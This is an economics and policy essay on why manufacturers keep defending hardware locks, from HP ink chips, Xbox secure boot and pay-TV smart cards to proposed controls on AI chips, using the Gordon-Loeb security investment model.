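# Manufacturers' incentives to defend hardware locks, from game consoles to AI chips

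## Hardware locks and what it takes to defend one

A hardware lock is a technical restriction in a device's chip, firmware or drivers that stops the owner from using the device in some way. Game consoles reject copied games, satellite television receivers shut out viewers who have not paid, and many printers will not work with another company's ink. Engineers usually treat such locks as a matter of design, such as how strong the cryptography is and how well the chip resists tampering, but a lock also needs upkeep. People look for ways round it for as long as the device is worth using, and the seller has to decide how much to spend on stopping them. This commercial decision has also become a matter of public policy, because governments now want the companies that sell AI chips (the high-end processors that data centres use to train and run AI models) to restrict their own products.

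### A printer and its ink

HP sells some printers with a feature it calls dynamic security. The printer checks a small chip on the ink cartridge before it prints. A cartridge with another company's chip may fail the check, but a refilled cartridge that keeps its original HP chip passes, so the printer is testing the chip and not the ink. HP, which also sells ink, says the feature protects print quality and its intellectual property.

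HP keeps the block effective by sending firmware updates over the internet, and it warns customers that an update can shut out other companies' cartridges, "including cartridges that work today". A 2016 update stopped some cartridges with cloned security chips "even if they had previously functioned", as HP put it. Customers suddenly could not print, and activists protested. Fortune (2016) reported that HP then promised an optional update to remove the block from the affected OfficeJet printers. HP kept the feature, and its support pages continued to describe it.

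This case, like every other case of a hardware lock, involves four parties. The maker, here HP, designs and sells the locked device or chip. Someone wants the restriction, and here that is also HP. The owner bought the printer and has it at home. The attacker tries to defeat the lock. Here the attackers are companies that clone HP's chips, but in other cases the attacker may be a hobbyist, a criminal, a security researcher or the owner.

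HP wanted its own lock, but often the party that wants a restriction is not the hardware's maker and has different incentives. A film studio that builds no disc players may want players that reject copied discs. A government may want a processor that runs only under a licence, one of the designs discussed in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A lock that a maker builds at the request of a government or another industry is an imposed lock.

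Most computer security protects a device's owner from outsiders, but a hardware lock must also protect the device from its owner. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a report on a conference talk about Microsoft's Xbox console, compares the engineers' task to building a secure shelter on "hostile territory". The owner of a locked device has unrestricted physical access to it from the first day. Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides, repeated an old rule that once a "bad guy" has such access to your computer, it is no longer your computer.

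A lock's durability is how long it keeps most users from doing what it forbids, not how long it takes somebody to first defeat it. A specialist with a laboratory may get past a lock that goes on stopping everyone else for years. A defeated lock can also become effective again. HP says that cartridges with other companies' chips may work for a period and "then cease to function" as the check changes.

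### Firmware, signatures, secure boot, drivers and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device's hardware, and it stays in memory when the power goes off. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that manufacturers often install it permanently, so some devices never receive an update.

Signed software carries a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The maker keeps the key, and the device runs only software whose signature passes the check. Secure boot starts these checks when the device is switched on. A small piece of code in the chip checks the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then checks the one after it, up to the operating system. This sequence, called a chain of trust, is meant to ensure that the system starts in a known state, according to a UT Austin lecture. On a PC, secure boot helps ensure that the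 machine starts only with software the manufacturer trusts, according to the security company Tripwire. Most PC owners welcome this, but on a console the same mechanism keeps owners from running software of their choice.

The first link in the chain, the code that starts the device, needs the most care because the maker can update all the software above it but has to make a new chip to correct the code itself. On the Xbox One, launched in 2013, Microsoft signed and protected each layer of software separately and tied the layers to changing keys, so that an attacker who breaks one version gains no hold on the next. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, identifies one exception, the small piece of starting code that Microsoft burned into the chip.

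A driver is the software an operating system uses to control a component such as a graphics card. Owners routinely replace drivers and can often reinstall an old one, so a lock that depends on a driver is only as effective as the installed version.

Attestation is a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the state of its software, sent to a remote server. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on controlling access to AI models, outlines a scheme in which chips would attest at regular intervals and a licensing authority would check the results. Chips already in data centres, some of which predate attestation features, would remain outside the scheme for a substantial transition period.

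### The forms that effort takes

Enforcement effort is the money and work a maker puts into keeping a lock effective, before and after it sells the product, and much of it is unrelated to engineering.

| When | Form of effort | What the maker does | What outsiders usually learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Security staff | Employs engineers to design the lock and search it for weak points | A few names and job titles |
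| Before sale | Outside testing | Pays independent specialists to attack the lock before customers can | Almost nothing |
| Before sale | Money spent on the chip | Gives up design time, chip area or performance for protective circuits | The finished chip, without its cost |
| After sale | Patches | Sends out software or firmware that closes a hole | Dates and version numbers |
| After sale | New chip revisions | Changes the silicon in later units when an update cannot reach the flaw | A new model, or what researchers find when they open it |
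| After sale | Bans | Cuts modified devices off from its online service | Owners' complaints, now and then a total |
| After sale | Lawsuits | Sues people who sell the means of breaking the lock | Court filings |
| After sale | Bounties | Pays researchers who report flaws privately | The price list, seldom the sum paid out |
| After sale | Replacement of broken parts | Swaps compromised parts, such as the smart cards in television receivers | The swap, and sometimes a charge in the accounts |

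Manufacturers can start work on a lock years before the device goes on sale. According to *Tony Chen*, a Microsoft staff profile, Chen began working against cheating and piracy on Xbox in 2011, two years before the Xbox One appeared, and worked with Microsoft's hardware team and the chip company AMD. Design choices made in those years also determine how much a later patch can achieve. Because the Xbox One's layers are separate and its keys change, Microsoft can replace a layer that an attacker has broken. On a device without that design, the same patch might leave the attacker with keys that open the next version too.

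Bans and lawsuits can discourage people from bypassing a lock, but they don't fix the flaw that makes it possible. A console maker that bans modified machines cuts their owners off from online play. If most owners would rather keep the online service than bypass the lock, a ban can be enough to keep the lock effective.

A manufacturer has already paid for a lock's design and testing by the time the product goes on sale. Patches, lawsuits and new revisions come later, and someone inside the company has to justify each of them against other uses for the same engineers and lawyers, usually while the product is getting old. This timing matters a good deal for locks imposed by a government, because the government can inspect a lock on the day of sale but will find it much harder to judge whether the company is willing to keep paying to defend it.

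### The claim to test

Suppose two makers sell devices with locks of the same design, and a researcher publishes a flaw that affects both. The first maker loses income whenever an owner gets past the lock, so it has reason to patch the flaw that week, sue anyone who sells the workaround and change the next batch of chips. The second maker built its lock because a government wanted one. It earns its money from the sale, however the owner uses the device, and news of the flaw may even attract buyers, so it has little reason to write a patch quickly. A year later, the first maker's lock may again stop nearly everyone while the second's stops almost no one, even though the two locks were technically the same at launch.

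The claim is that a lock's durability depends on its quality and on the maker's stake, which is roughly what the maker loses when the lock fails, minus what it earns on sales that the failure allows. A strong version of this claim already faces counterexamples. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, observed that makers had designed nearly every game console since the first Atari to prevent piracy, and that hackers had modified every one before his own generation of machines. Many of those makers had income to protect, and their locks still failed. HP had ink sales to protect, but partly retreated in 2016 because its block angered customers. Money at risk may explain why a maker keeps defending a lock, but it doesn't guarantee that the defense succeeds.

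A lock can also last because it is well designed or because few attackers want to break it, which makes the effect of the maker's effort hard to isolate. In his talk on how Microsoft achieved its record, Chen credited design. A lock that nobody wants to break will last without any effort. The useful comparisons are therefore between locks that are similar in design and in their appeal to attackers but differ in who bears the loss when they fail. If imposed locks lasted as long as comparable locks that makers wanted for themselves, the claim would be wrong.

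### Why effort is easy to miss

Accounts of broken locks nearly always include a date, but what Microsoft spent defending the Xbox One is much harder to find out. Chen said that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had been on sale for close to six years without a break that allowed piracy or cheating. That is now out of date for the Xbox One, since a speaker at RE//verse gave a talk called "Hacking the Xbox One" in 2026. Brown (2020), a program manager at Microsoft's security response centre, announced bounties of up to $20,000 for flaws in the Xbox network. She described them as a supplement to "existing investments", internal testing and private programmes, but gave no sum for any of these. The only public price is in Microsoft's *Xbox Bounty Program*, which offers $400 to $20,000. Its stated subject is the online network and services, so these amounts are a poor guide to what Microsoft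 spends on the lock inside the console.

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is no more forthcoming about its work against smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), written testimony to a US Senate committee in December, the chief executive said that Nvidia invests "so significantly" in trade compliance, but gave neither a budget nor a headcount. A few days earlier, the company had announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its tool for verifying where chips are, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia did not disclose how it would enforce this or what penalty would follow. Investigators learn a little more than journalists, but only after something has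 gone wrong. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a critic of the company, was still guessing after his committee heard from Nvidia's general counsel. He says in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) that Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip making company".

Manufacturers have ordinary reasons for keeping quiet about the work of defending a lock. Details of their testing help attackers, and the spending is spread across the budgets for chip design, legal work and customer support, so the company may have no single figure. Successful defense also tends to produce no event to report. Engineers do give talks about design, however, so an outsider who has the launch date, the date of the break and a good talk about the architecture will naturally credit the architecture for how long the lock lasted.

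Research on AI hardware has a similar slant. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) contains nine example research questions on compute (computing power). They cover how secure existing protections are, how to update the controlling firmware safely, and whether a chip could destroy itself when someone tampers with it. None is about how much effort the maker will put into maintaining the mechanism.

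Some signs of a company's effort to defend a lock are public, such as the time between the announcement of a flaw and the patch, the number of chip revisions, court filings, and mass replacements of cards. These signs are useful but biased, because a company that sues looks busier than one that quietly pays for better testing.

### AI chips

Governments look to AI chips as a point of control because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued, they are physical goods that a seller can withhold and that very few companies make. That makes the seller the obvious company to restrict them. HP loses an ink sale when its check fails, but Nvidia has already been paid when somebody smuggles one of its processors into China, so any loss would come indirectly, such as through a fine or a tighter export rule. The Semiconductor Industry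 Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements of a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass, and by his own account Nvidia put nothing in writing. If he is right, Nvidia could build the control, and it is harder to predict how much work it would put into repeatedly patching a restriction that loses it customers.

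## Working out what a broken lock costs its maker

To predict how hard a maker will defend a lock, an outsider first has to estimate what a failure would cost it. This cost, the maker's stake, is roughly the revenue the maker itself loses when owners get past the lock, plus the penalties it can expect to pay and the damage to its customers' trust, minus the profit it earns on sales that happen only because the lock failed.

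Lost revenue is easy to overstate. When the owner of an HP printer uses another company's cartridge, HP loses the price of a cartridge but saves the cost of making one, so it loses only the difference. HP loses nothing if the owner would have stopped printing rather than pay its price. Companies seeking support from a court or legislature have a reason to count every bypassed lock as a lost sale, so outsiders should treat their totals as upper limits.

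People tend to forget the profit on sales that a broken lock allows. Some buyers who are put off by a lock buy the device, or several, once there is a way around it, and the maker keeps the profit. The expected cost of a penalty is its size multiplied by the chance that the maker will pay it, so a $100 million fine that regulators would impose one time in five counts as $20 million. The effect on trust is the hardest to estimate and can be positive or negative. Business customers may leave a company whose security failed in public, but HP's customers were angry in 2016 because its lock worked.

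The four makers in this table are invented, with sums in millions of dollars.

| Invented maker | Own revenue lost | Expected penalties | Damage to trust | Profit on sales the failure allows | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the device near cost and earns on what people use with it | 380 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 400 |
| Earns mostly on the device and a little afterwards | 90 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
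| Added the lock for another industry, under a contract with a fine | 0 | 30 | 10 | 39 | 1 |
| Added the lock for a government that seldom fines anyone | 0 | 20 | 5 | 75 | −50 |

The maker with a stake of 1 has large sums on both sides that nearly cancel, so a small change in either would move its total well above or below zero. The maker with a stake of −50 is $50 million better off if its lock fails. The government that asked for that lock may lose a great deal, but the maker's total doesn't include that loss.

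### How much a firm should spend

Given what a manufacturer stands to lose from a broken lock, a model of security spending can help predict how much effort it will put into defending the lock. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect information such as a customer list. They added that their model could offer insights into protecting other assets, and it fits a hardware lock fairly well.

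A firm will lose L if a breach happens. If it spends nothing more on security, an attack succeeds with probability v, which Gordon and Loeb call the vulnerability. If it spends z, the probability falls to S(z,v), the breach function. The spending therefore cuts the expected loss from vL to S(z,v)L, and after subtracting its cost the firm gains

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

A firm that is indifferent to risk chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum lowers the chance to zero. The firm should then keep spending until the last dollar cuts its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Their L includes the chance that anyone attacks. For a popular locked device that chance is close to one, so L can be the stake itself.

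To get numerical results, Gordon and Loeb tried two families of breach function, v/(αz+1)^β and v^(αz+1), in which α and β measure how much security a dollar buys. In both families, the best spend never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss vL, and it is usually well below that.

In the second family, very vulnerable assets are so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on them. With α at 0.00001 and a potential loss of $400,000, the best spend is zero when v is below roughly 10%, because the asset is safe enough, and zero again when v is above roughly 70%, because the money would reduce the risk too little. A maker with a lot to lose may therefore be right to give up on a badly designed lock, and an outsider who sees no patches cannot conclude from that alone that the maker had little to lose.

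### A worked example

This example is invented too. Take the simplest member of the first family, S = v/(z+1), with money in millions of dollars and v at 0.5, so that a lock on which the maker spends nothing more has an even chance of failing. The last dollar pays for itself when vL/(z+1)² = 1, which gives

z = √(vL) − 1

| Stake (L) | Expected loss with no spending (vL) | Best spend (z) | Chance that the lock fails |
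|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 13.1 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 6.1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| −50 | −25 (a gain) | 0 | 50% |

A stake four times as large roughly doubles the spending and halves the chance of failure. The two makers that spend anything spend 7% and 12% of their expected loss, well below the 37% ceiling and the 25% maximum for this breach function. A maker with a stake of $2 million or less does best to spend nothing, so the makers with stakes of $1 million and −$50 million do nothing. The maker at −$50 million would start spending only if extra expected penalties exceeded $52 million.

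Gordon and Loeb considered only positive losses, so the bottom row applies their model outside that range, and its 50% probably overstates the lock's strength. The maker also chooses v when it designs the product. A company that gains from failure has no reason to build a lock with even odds of holding, and it may build a weaker one that still satisfies whoever asked for it.

### The 37% ceiling and its counterexamples

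Gordon and Loeb proved their ceiling for the two families but left open whether it held for every breach function that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He started from the function v(1 − z/b)^k, in which a finite sum b buys perfect security. With k just above 2, the best spend comes close to half the expected loss, and he explained how to adjust the function to meet all the original conditions with the same result. Without a technical smoothness requirement, k can approach 1 and the best spend can approach the whole expected loss. In that case each dollar buys almost as much security as the one before, so a firm that finds the first dollar worthwhile will want to spend nearly all of b. Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Hausken, whose functions departed further from the original conditions.

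Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found that the ceiling does hold for a broad class of breach functions, those that are log-convex. Log-convexity means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. If P is the expected loss that remains at the best spend z, log-convexity implies that vL is at least P·e^(z/P). So z, as a share of vL, is at most (z/P)·e^(−z/P), which never exceeds 1/e.

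The ceiling is still cited as a general rule. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool for companies, says the best investment is "always" at or below 37% of the expected loss. But *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and rewards. In that model, a defender may rationally spend up to the full loss, and the Gordon-Loeb figure is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability.

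For judging a maker, the ceiling on spending matters less than the fact that a larger stake justifies spending more. An extra million spent on a lock is worth the stake multiplied by the drop in the chance of failure. If that is more than a million when the stake is 100 million, it is also more when the stake is 400 million. This holds for any curve relating spending to the chance of failure, as long as spending lowers that chance, and Lelarge's more general theorem covers spending that comes in lumps.

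The dollar amounts deserve much less confidence. Willemson saw no reason to think that either of the original families of functions describes any real decline in vulnerability. The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *World Class Faculty & Research* (2007) reported that researchers had tested the model in several settings and "at least partially confirmed" it, but Gordon and Loeb taught at that school. The model is useful for ranking makers by how much effort to expect from them, but it is a poor way to forecast their budgets.

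### When someone else bears the loss

The government's loss is missing from the first table, which is an example of a general problem in computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science*, Anderson and Moore argued that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer from the failure. In their view, bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does.

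Anderson and Moore take one example from the economist Hal Varian, who asked in 2000 why people spent so little on antivirus software. A typical virus at the time used infected computers to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A consumer might pay $20 to save his own hard disk but not to save Microsoft's website. Anderson and Moore also describe a model by Danezis and Anderson in which a censor attacks a file-sharing network and each member sets a budget for defense. Members who store the files they care about set higher budgets than members who must all store the same mix, most of which they would not have chosen. A maker with an imposed lock similarly has to defend something that matters mainly to someone else.

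The usual remedy is to make the party that can best manage a risk liable for it. This is harder when nobody can see what that party does. Economists call this a hidden action problem, and their standard example is an insured driver who grows careless because the insurer cannot watch him. The same problem arises with a maker's work on a lock after the sale.

The best-known evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer, Dorothy Judd, disputed withdrawals from her account, Citibank argued that its systems could not be wrong. The judge ruled that this argument placed an impossible burden of proof on her. Afterwards, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud. British banks told complaining customers that they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a friend or relative.

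Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* puts the cost of customers' false claims under the American rule at about $15,000 a year for each American bank, too little to justify a serious security programme. British bankers had predicted an avalanche of such claims. If $15,000 were a bank's whole expected loss, the 37% rule would allow it to spend about $5,500 a year on the problem. Banks in riskier places such as New York and Los Angeles installed cameras at their cash machines, which helped to settle disputes.

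Anderson and Moore write that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud". They explain the fraud as moral hazard: bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, and they became careless. The spending is harder to reconcile with the model, in which a bank with less to lose should spend less. Anderson's explanation concerns security modules, tamper-resistant computers that handle customers' PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them. British banks used these modules, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson reported that, according to salesmen, only 300 American processing centres had bought modules by late 1990, although at least 1,000 banks did their own processing. He concluded that the British banks wanted the modules as proof of diligence when they fought customers' claims. American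 banks had to refund the money anyway, so they could gain only the security benefit, and most of them decided that it was not worth the price.

This evidence has weaknesses. Anderson was advising the hundreds of customers who were suing British banks, he and Moore gave no totals for fraud or spending in either country, and the two banking systems differed in more than their liability rules. Still, the comparison shows how the penalties line of the account can mislead. If a maker can escape a fine by showing that it took reasonable care, it will spend money on evidence of care, and the lock may be no stronger for it. Anyone estimating the penalties needs to know whether they follow from the failure of the lock or from missing paperwork.

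### Reputation, law, habit and error

Companies do not decide everything by weighing a stake against a cost, and the account covers some of their other motives better than others. It includes reputation, and there is some evidence that reputation matters. Anderson and Moore cite work by Arora and colleagues, who found that software vendors fixed flaws more quickly when someone had disclosed them publicly. Reputation is a weaker force before the sale, because few buyers can tell a secure product from an insecure one and they will not pay extra for a quality they cannot check. When an imposed lock fails, the device's owners may be glad. The maker then mainly risks losing the trust of the government or industry that asked for the lock, and that loss belongs in the account only if that party can reward or punish the maker.

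The account includes the law only as expected penalties. But some companies obey rules they expect nobody to enforce, because their lawyers insist or their engineers would object to breaking them, and the four lines leave this out. If a maker with a stake of zero or less kept patching its lock for years, that would suggest such motives were strong.

Gordon and Loeb's model only partly accounts for habit. A company that already employs security engineers can defend one more lock cheaply, and the model's measures of productivity can reflect this. A company without such staff has to hire them first, and Gordon and Loeb note that a large enough fixed cost would make any investment pointless. They left out cases where the people who decide on security have different interests from the firm. Anderson expected managers to implement just enough security to avoid blame, and to ask the internal auditors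 for guidance so that others would share any blame.

A firm can also misjudge its own stake. Gordon and Loeb use the firm's own estimate of the loss and admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. British banks' claims about cash machine errors suggest how wrong an estimate can be. In June 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected no more than two in three million transactions. During the lawsuit the claim rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as many, and Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000. Banks that turned complaints away kept no central record of them, so they were unlikely to find the right figure. If the invented maker with a stake of 400 underestimated it by the same factor of 44, it would spend $1.1 million instead of $13.1 million, and its lock would have a 23% chance of failing instead of 3.5%.

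Engineers complain instead that security does not rise in proportion to spending. The model already allows for much of this. It assumes diminishing returns, and Gordon and Loeb mention in a footnote that the 37% result survives for one of their two families even if no amount of spending can remove part of the risk. A flaw in code that the maker has burned into the chip is such a risk, at least until the next chip. But the model does not allow for spending a large sum on the wrong thing, because z is simply money and every dollar helps a little. When Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines, he found that nearly all of it came from blunders in design, management and daily operation, which the costly cryptographic hardware did not prevent.

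Gordon and Loeb also treat the threat as fixed, but attackers adapt. A lock that matters more to its maker is often worth more to whoever breaks it, so the makers that spend most may also face the strongest attackers. The maker is also not always the only defender. Anderson and Moore compare a system to a city under siege, where each family guards one stretch of the wall and the laziest family decides the outcome. If a lock depends on a chip designer, a company that assembles the machines and a distributor that checks the buyers, the estimate has to include what each of them stands to lose, and the one with the least to lose may matter most.

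Finally, the model has a single period, in which the firm spends once and immediately learns the outcome. In practice, a maker decides again every time somebody finds a flaw, and by then less is usually at stake because it has already collected most of the revenue that the lock protected. Suppose a flaw found in the sixth year returns the hypothetical lock to even odds of failing, when only $2 million of the original $400 million is still at risk. The formula then gives a best spend of zero, even if a million people still use the device.

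## Pay television, where every subscription was at stake

A satellite television company collects money from its customers every month for as long as they keep watching, so even as the equipment ages, a broken lock can cost it as much in the tenth year as in the first. Pay television is therefore a good place to look for evidence that a large stake leads companies to keep defending their locks.

Operators such as DirecTV in the United States and BSkyB in Britain send out a single signal that any dish in the area can pick up, so they scramble it to keep people who have not paid from watching. Each subscriber has a set-top box that holds a smart card, a plastic card with a computer chip in it. Messages in the broadcast update the card with the channels its owner has bought. For those channels, the card generates codes that the box uses to unscramble the picture. The industry calls this system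 conditional access.

The box accepts codes from whatever card is in the slot. Someone who copies a paid-up card, or reprograms a genuine one, can watch without paying. Pirate viewers add almost nothing to the operator's costs, because the signal is already being broadcast, but the operator loses any subscription they would otherwise have bought.

### What the pirates cost

DirecTV received an average of $58.70 a month from each subscriber in 2001, or about $704 a year, according to DirecTV Holdings' 2003 annual report (*Form 10-K*). Programming and related costs, which rose with the number of subscribers, took about 40% of its revenue. Each lost subscription therefore cost it roughly $424 a year.

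Nobody knows how many pirates there were. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that DirecTV disabled "hundreds of thousands" of illegal cards in one attack in January 2001. *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*, a post on the programmer's blog Coding Horror, estimated 100,000 for the same attack, but also repeated a Wired article that gave only tens of thousands.

The revenue lost to each pirate is just as uncertain. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* reported that a pirate card opened every channel, which would normally cost more than $200 a month, but doubted that people who watched for nothing would ever have paid. The table gives several estimates of the loss for 100,000 pirates and for 300,000, an assumed figure for "hundreds of thousands". The one-in-four share in the last row is also an assumption.

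| Assumption | Yearly loss per pirate | 100,000 pirates | 300,000 pirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pirate would have bought every channel | $2,400 | $240 million | $720 million |
| Every pirate would have bought an average subscription | $704 | $70 million | $211 million |
| The same, minus programming costs | $424 | $42 million | $127 million |
| The same, but only one pirate in four would have subscribed | $106 | $11 million | $32 million |

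The highest figure is nearly 70 times the lowest, and the companies that published totals had reasons to choose high ones. Canal+, the French operator, claimed more than $1 billion in a lawsuit against a competitor. ITV Digital, a British operator that closed in 2002, claimed a loss of £100 million, according to a press article from that year reposted on the blog The Murdoch Empire and Its Nest of Vipers (2012). The article put the number of pirate viewers between 100,000 and 500,000, which implies a loss of £200 to £1,000 per pirate viewer. A failing company also has a motive to blame piracy for its troubles.

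All these totals leave out the paying customers who might have turned to piracy if the operator had done nothing. DirecTV had revenue of $5.6 billion in 2001, and most of it depended on subscribers continuing to believe they had to pay.

### Who paid for the defense

Many operators bought their locks from specialist companies. The largest supplier discussed here was NDS, which made the cards for BSkyB and, for most of the period, DirecTV. News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media company, controlled NDS and also had interests in NDS's three largest customers.

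Operators paid NDS Group for each card and then paid continuing fees based on the number of subscribers or active cards, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2006). NDS warned investors that these fees could fall if someone broke the system. Cards and security services brought in $350.7 million in the year to June 2006, or 58% of its revenue. That was about $5.80 for each of the roughly 61 million cards in use on average that year. The report gives no standard price, so this average combines sales of new cards with the upkeep of old ones.

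NDS had also promised to replace most of its cards. Of the 65.0 million in use in June 2006, 55.9 million were covered by security maintenance contracts, typically lasting two to four years, that obliged NDS to supply a new card later. Operators had already paid it $134.1 million for replacements, which it could not count as revenue under accounting rules until it delivered the cards. If a security break forced an operator to change its cards early, NDS could face significant costs, lose some or all of its fees while it fixed the problem, and have its contract cancelled.

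Keeping this promise could have cost NDS more than its operating income of $130.7 million. NDS spent $83.0 million on the 24.4 million cards it delivered that year, or about $3.40 each before processing, so 55.9 million replacements would have cost roughly $190 million. It was unlikely to face that bill all at once, because each operator had its own cards and a pirate who broke one system had not broken the others. The promise still gave NDS a reason to build cards that lasted.

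A supplier that only sold cards would have weaker incentives to keep them secure. It might even profit from a break, since the operator would have to order millions of new ones. Under a maintenance contract, the supplier has already been paid for the next card, so replacing cards early reduces its profit. The operator still has far more to lose. NDS's $5.80 a year was less than 1% of what DirecTV collected from an average subscriber in 2003. The operator therefore has more reason than the supplier to replace the cards quickly.

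DirecTV decided in late 2001 to design its own cards, for similar reasons. Its executive vice president Dave Baylor said in Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* that some things were "so key to our business" that the company wanted the option to provide them itself. DirecTV would no longer have to ask a vendor for a new design and negotiate a fee before work could start. Its separation from NDS didn't last, however. News Corporation bought 34% of DirecTV's parent company in December 2003, and in 2006 DirecTV was NDS's largest customer, with 34% of its revenue.

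Other suppliers were also changing how they charged. In its *Annual report 2007*, Kudelski, the Swiss group behind the rival Nagravision system, said it expected a "major migration to service model" in 2008.

### New cards, destroyed cards and lawsuits

Pirates broke BSkyB's cards in the mid-1990s. According to a former employee quoted in the Australian Financial Review's *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (2002), the early cards did not carry the whole encryption algorithm because the supplier wanted to save money. BSkyB sent out new cards, pirates broke those as well, and the next generation included a custom chip that was harder to copy. DirecTV based its first American cards on a British design that pirates in Europe had already broken.

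By the spring of 2002, DirecTV was mailing its fourth generation of cards in eight years. It planned to send more than 15 million cards to over 10 million customers within six months, and it ran a channel to show them how to swap cards. Baylor put the cost at "several tens of millions of dollars". The cards cost less than $10 each, and DirecTV also had to pay for postage, printing and telephone support.

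Suppose the replacement cost $50 million. At $424 a year per subscriber, DirecTV would recover the money if about 118,000 pirates each subscribed for one year. If there were 300,000 pirates, two in five would have to subscribe, which seems optimistic. But the new cards also kept paying customers from becoming pirates, and retaining a little over 1% of subscribers for an extra year would cover the same bill, so DirecTV could justify the expense even if few pirates signed up.

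Between replacements, operators attacked pirate cards through the broadcast. NDS could send messages that altered all genuine cards so that counterfeit ones no longer matched the signal. DirecTV also studied seized cards and designed signals to disable them. Its best-known attack came on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reported that it wiped out the vast majority of the reprogrammed cards, which had once sold for several hundred dollars each and had let pirates watch free for four years. Pirates called the day Black Sunday. Christopher Tarnovsky, an engineer who worked for NDS, later claimed to have created the countermeasure. The attack wrote "GAME OVER" into the destroyed cards' memory as a signature.

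A DirecTV spokesman called this attack "by far our most successful effort", according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*. But the pirates recovered quickly, and Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* soon found dozens of websites selling workarounds. Another DirecTV representative described such attacks to the Los Angeles Business Journal as a "short-term solution", and the company was replacing every card little more than a year later.

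DirecTV also went to court. TerraDaily reported in 2001 that it had won judgments of $19 million and $34 million against pirates, though it could collect only what they were able to pay. Cards that were illegal in the United States were legal at the time in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to broadcast, so lawsuits could not easily stop the trade.

DirecTV then pursued individual buyers. According to Stanford CIS (2007), it accused "hundreds of thousands of individuals" of stealing its signal simply because they had bought smart card equipment, which also has legal uses. Stanford's law clinic had helped oppose DirecTV in court, so this is a critic's account. A federal appeals court eventually limited the damages DirecTV could claim.

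DirecTV's accounts don't show the total cost of fighting signal theft. The company counted the cost of its anti-piracy engineers under broadcast operations, which came to $119 million in 2001 and also included running the broadcast centres and insuring the satellites. Lawyers and replacement cards fell under other headings.

### The lawsuits against NDS

Suppliers competed on security, which NDS listed first among the things that set its products apart. A supplier could therefore gain when a rival's cards failed, and several operators accused NDS of causing such failures.

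Canal+ sued NDS in March 2002, alleging that NDS had cracked its smart cards and passed the code to a website that counterfeiters used (Next TV, *Canal Plus, NDS interact with legal system*). NDS denied the allegation. Its chief executive, Abe Peled, blamed Canal+'s "inferior" technology and said that people could hack any smart card if it stayed in use long enough. NDS's shares fell 26% on news of the allegation (Orwall, 2002, *NDS Denies Counterfeiting Charges By Canal Plus, Plans Countersuit*), so investors evidently valued its reputation.

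No court ruled on Canal+'s claims. Canal+'s owner, Vivendi, was heavily in debt and agreed to drop the case as part of a deal to sell Telepiù, its loss-making Italian operator, to News Corporation. CNNMoney's *Satellite Espionage?* (2003) reported a price of $893 million in cash and debt. The new company, Sky Italia, then moved all its subscribers to NDS cards. NDS gained a large customer, but News Corporation owned both NDS and Sky Italia, so the switch is weak evidence that operators left broken systems for better ones. DirecTV's suit against NDS, over breach of contract and trade secrets, also ended when News Corporation bought a stake in DirecTV's parent.

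EchoStar, the owner of Dish Network, took its case to trial. Its cards came from NagraStar, which it owned jointly with Kudelski. EchoStar alleged that NDS had taken the cards apart to learn how they worked and leaked the results on the internet to discredit NagraStar. EchoStar had replaced more than 9 million cards, according to Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008), and it sought about $1 billion.

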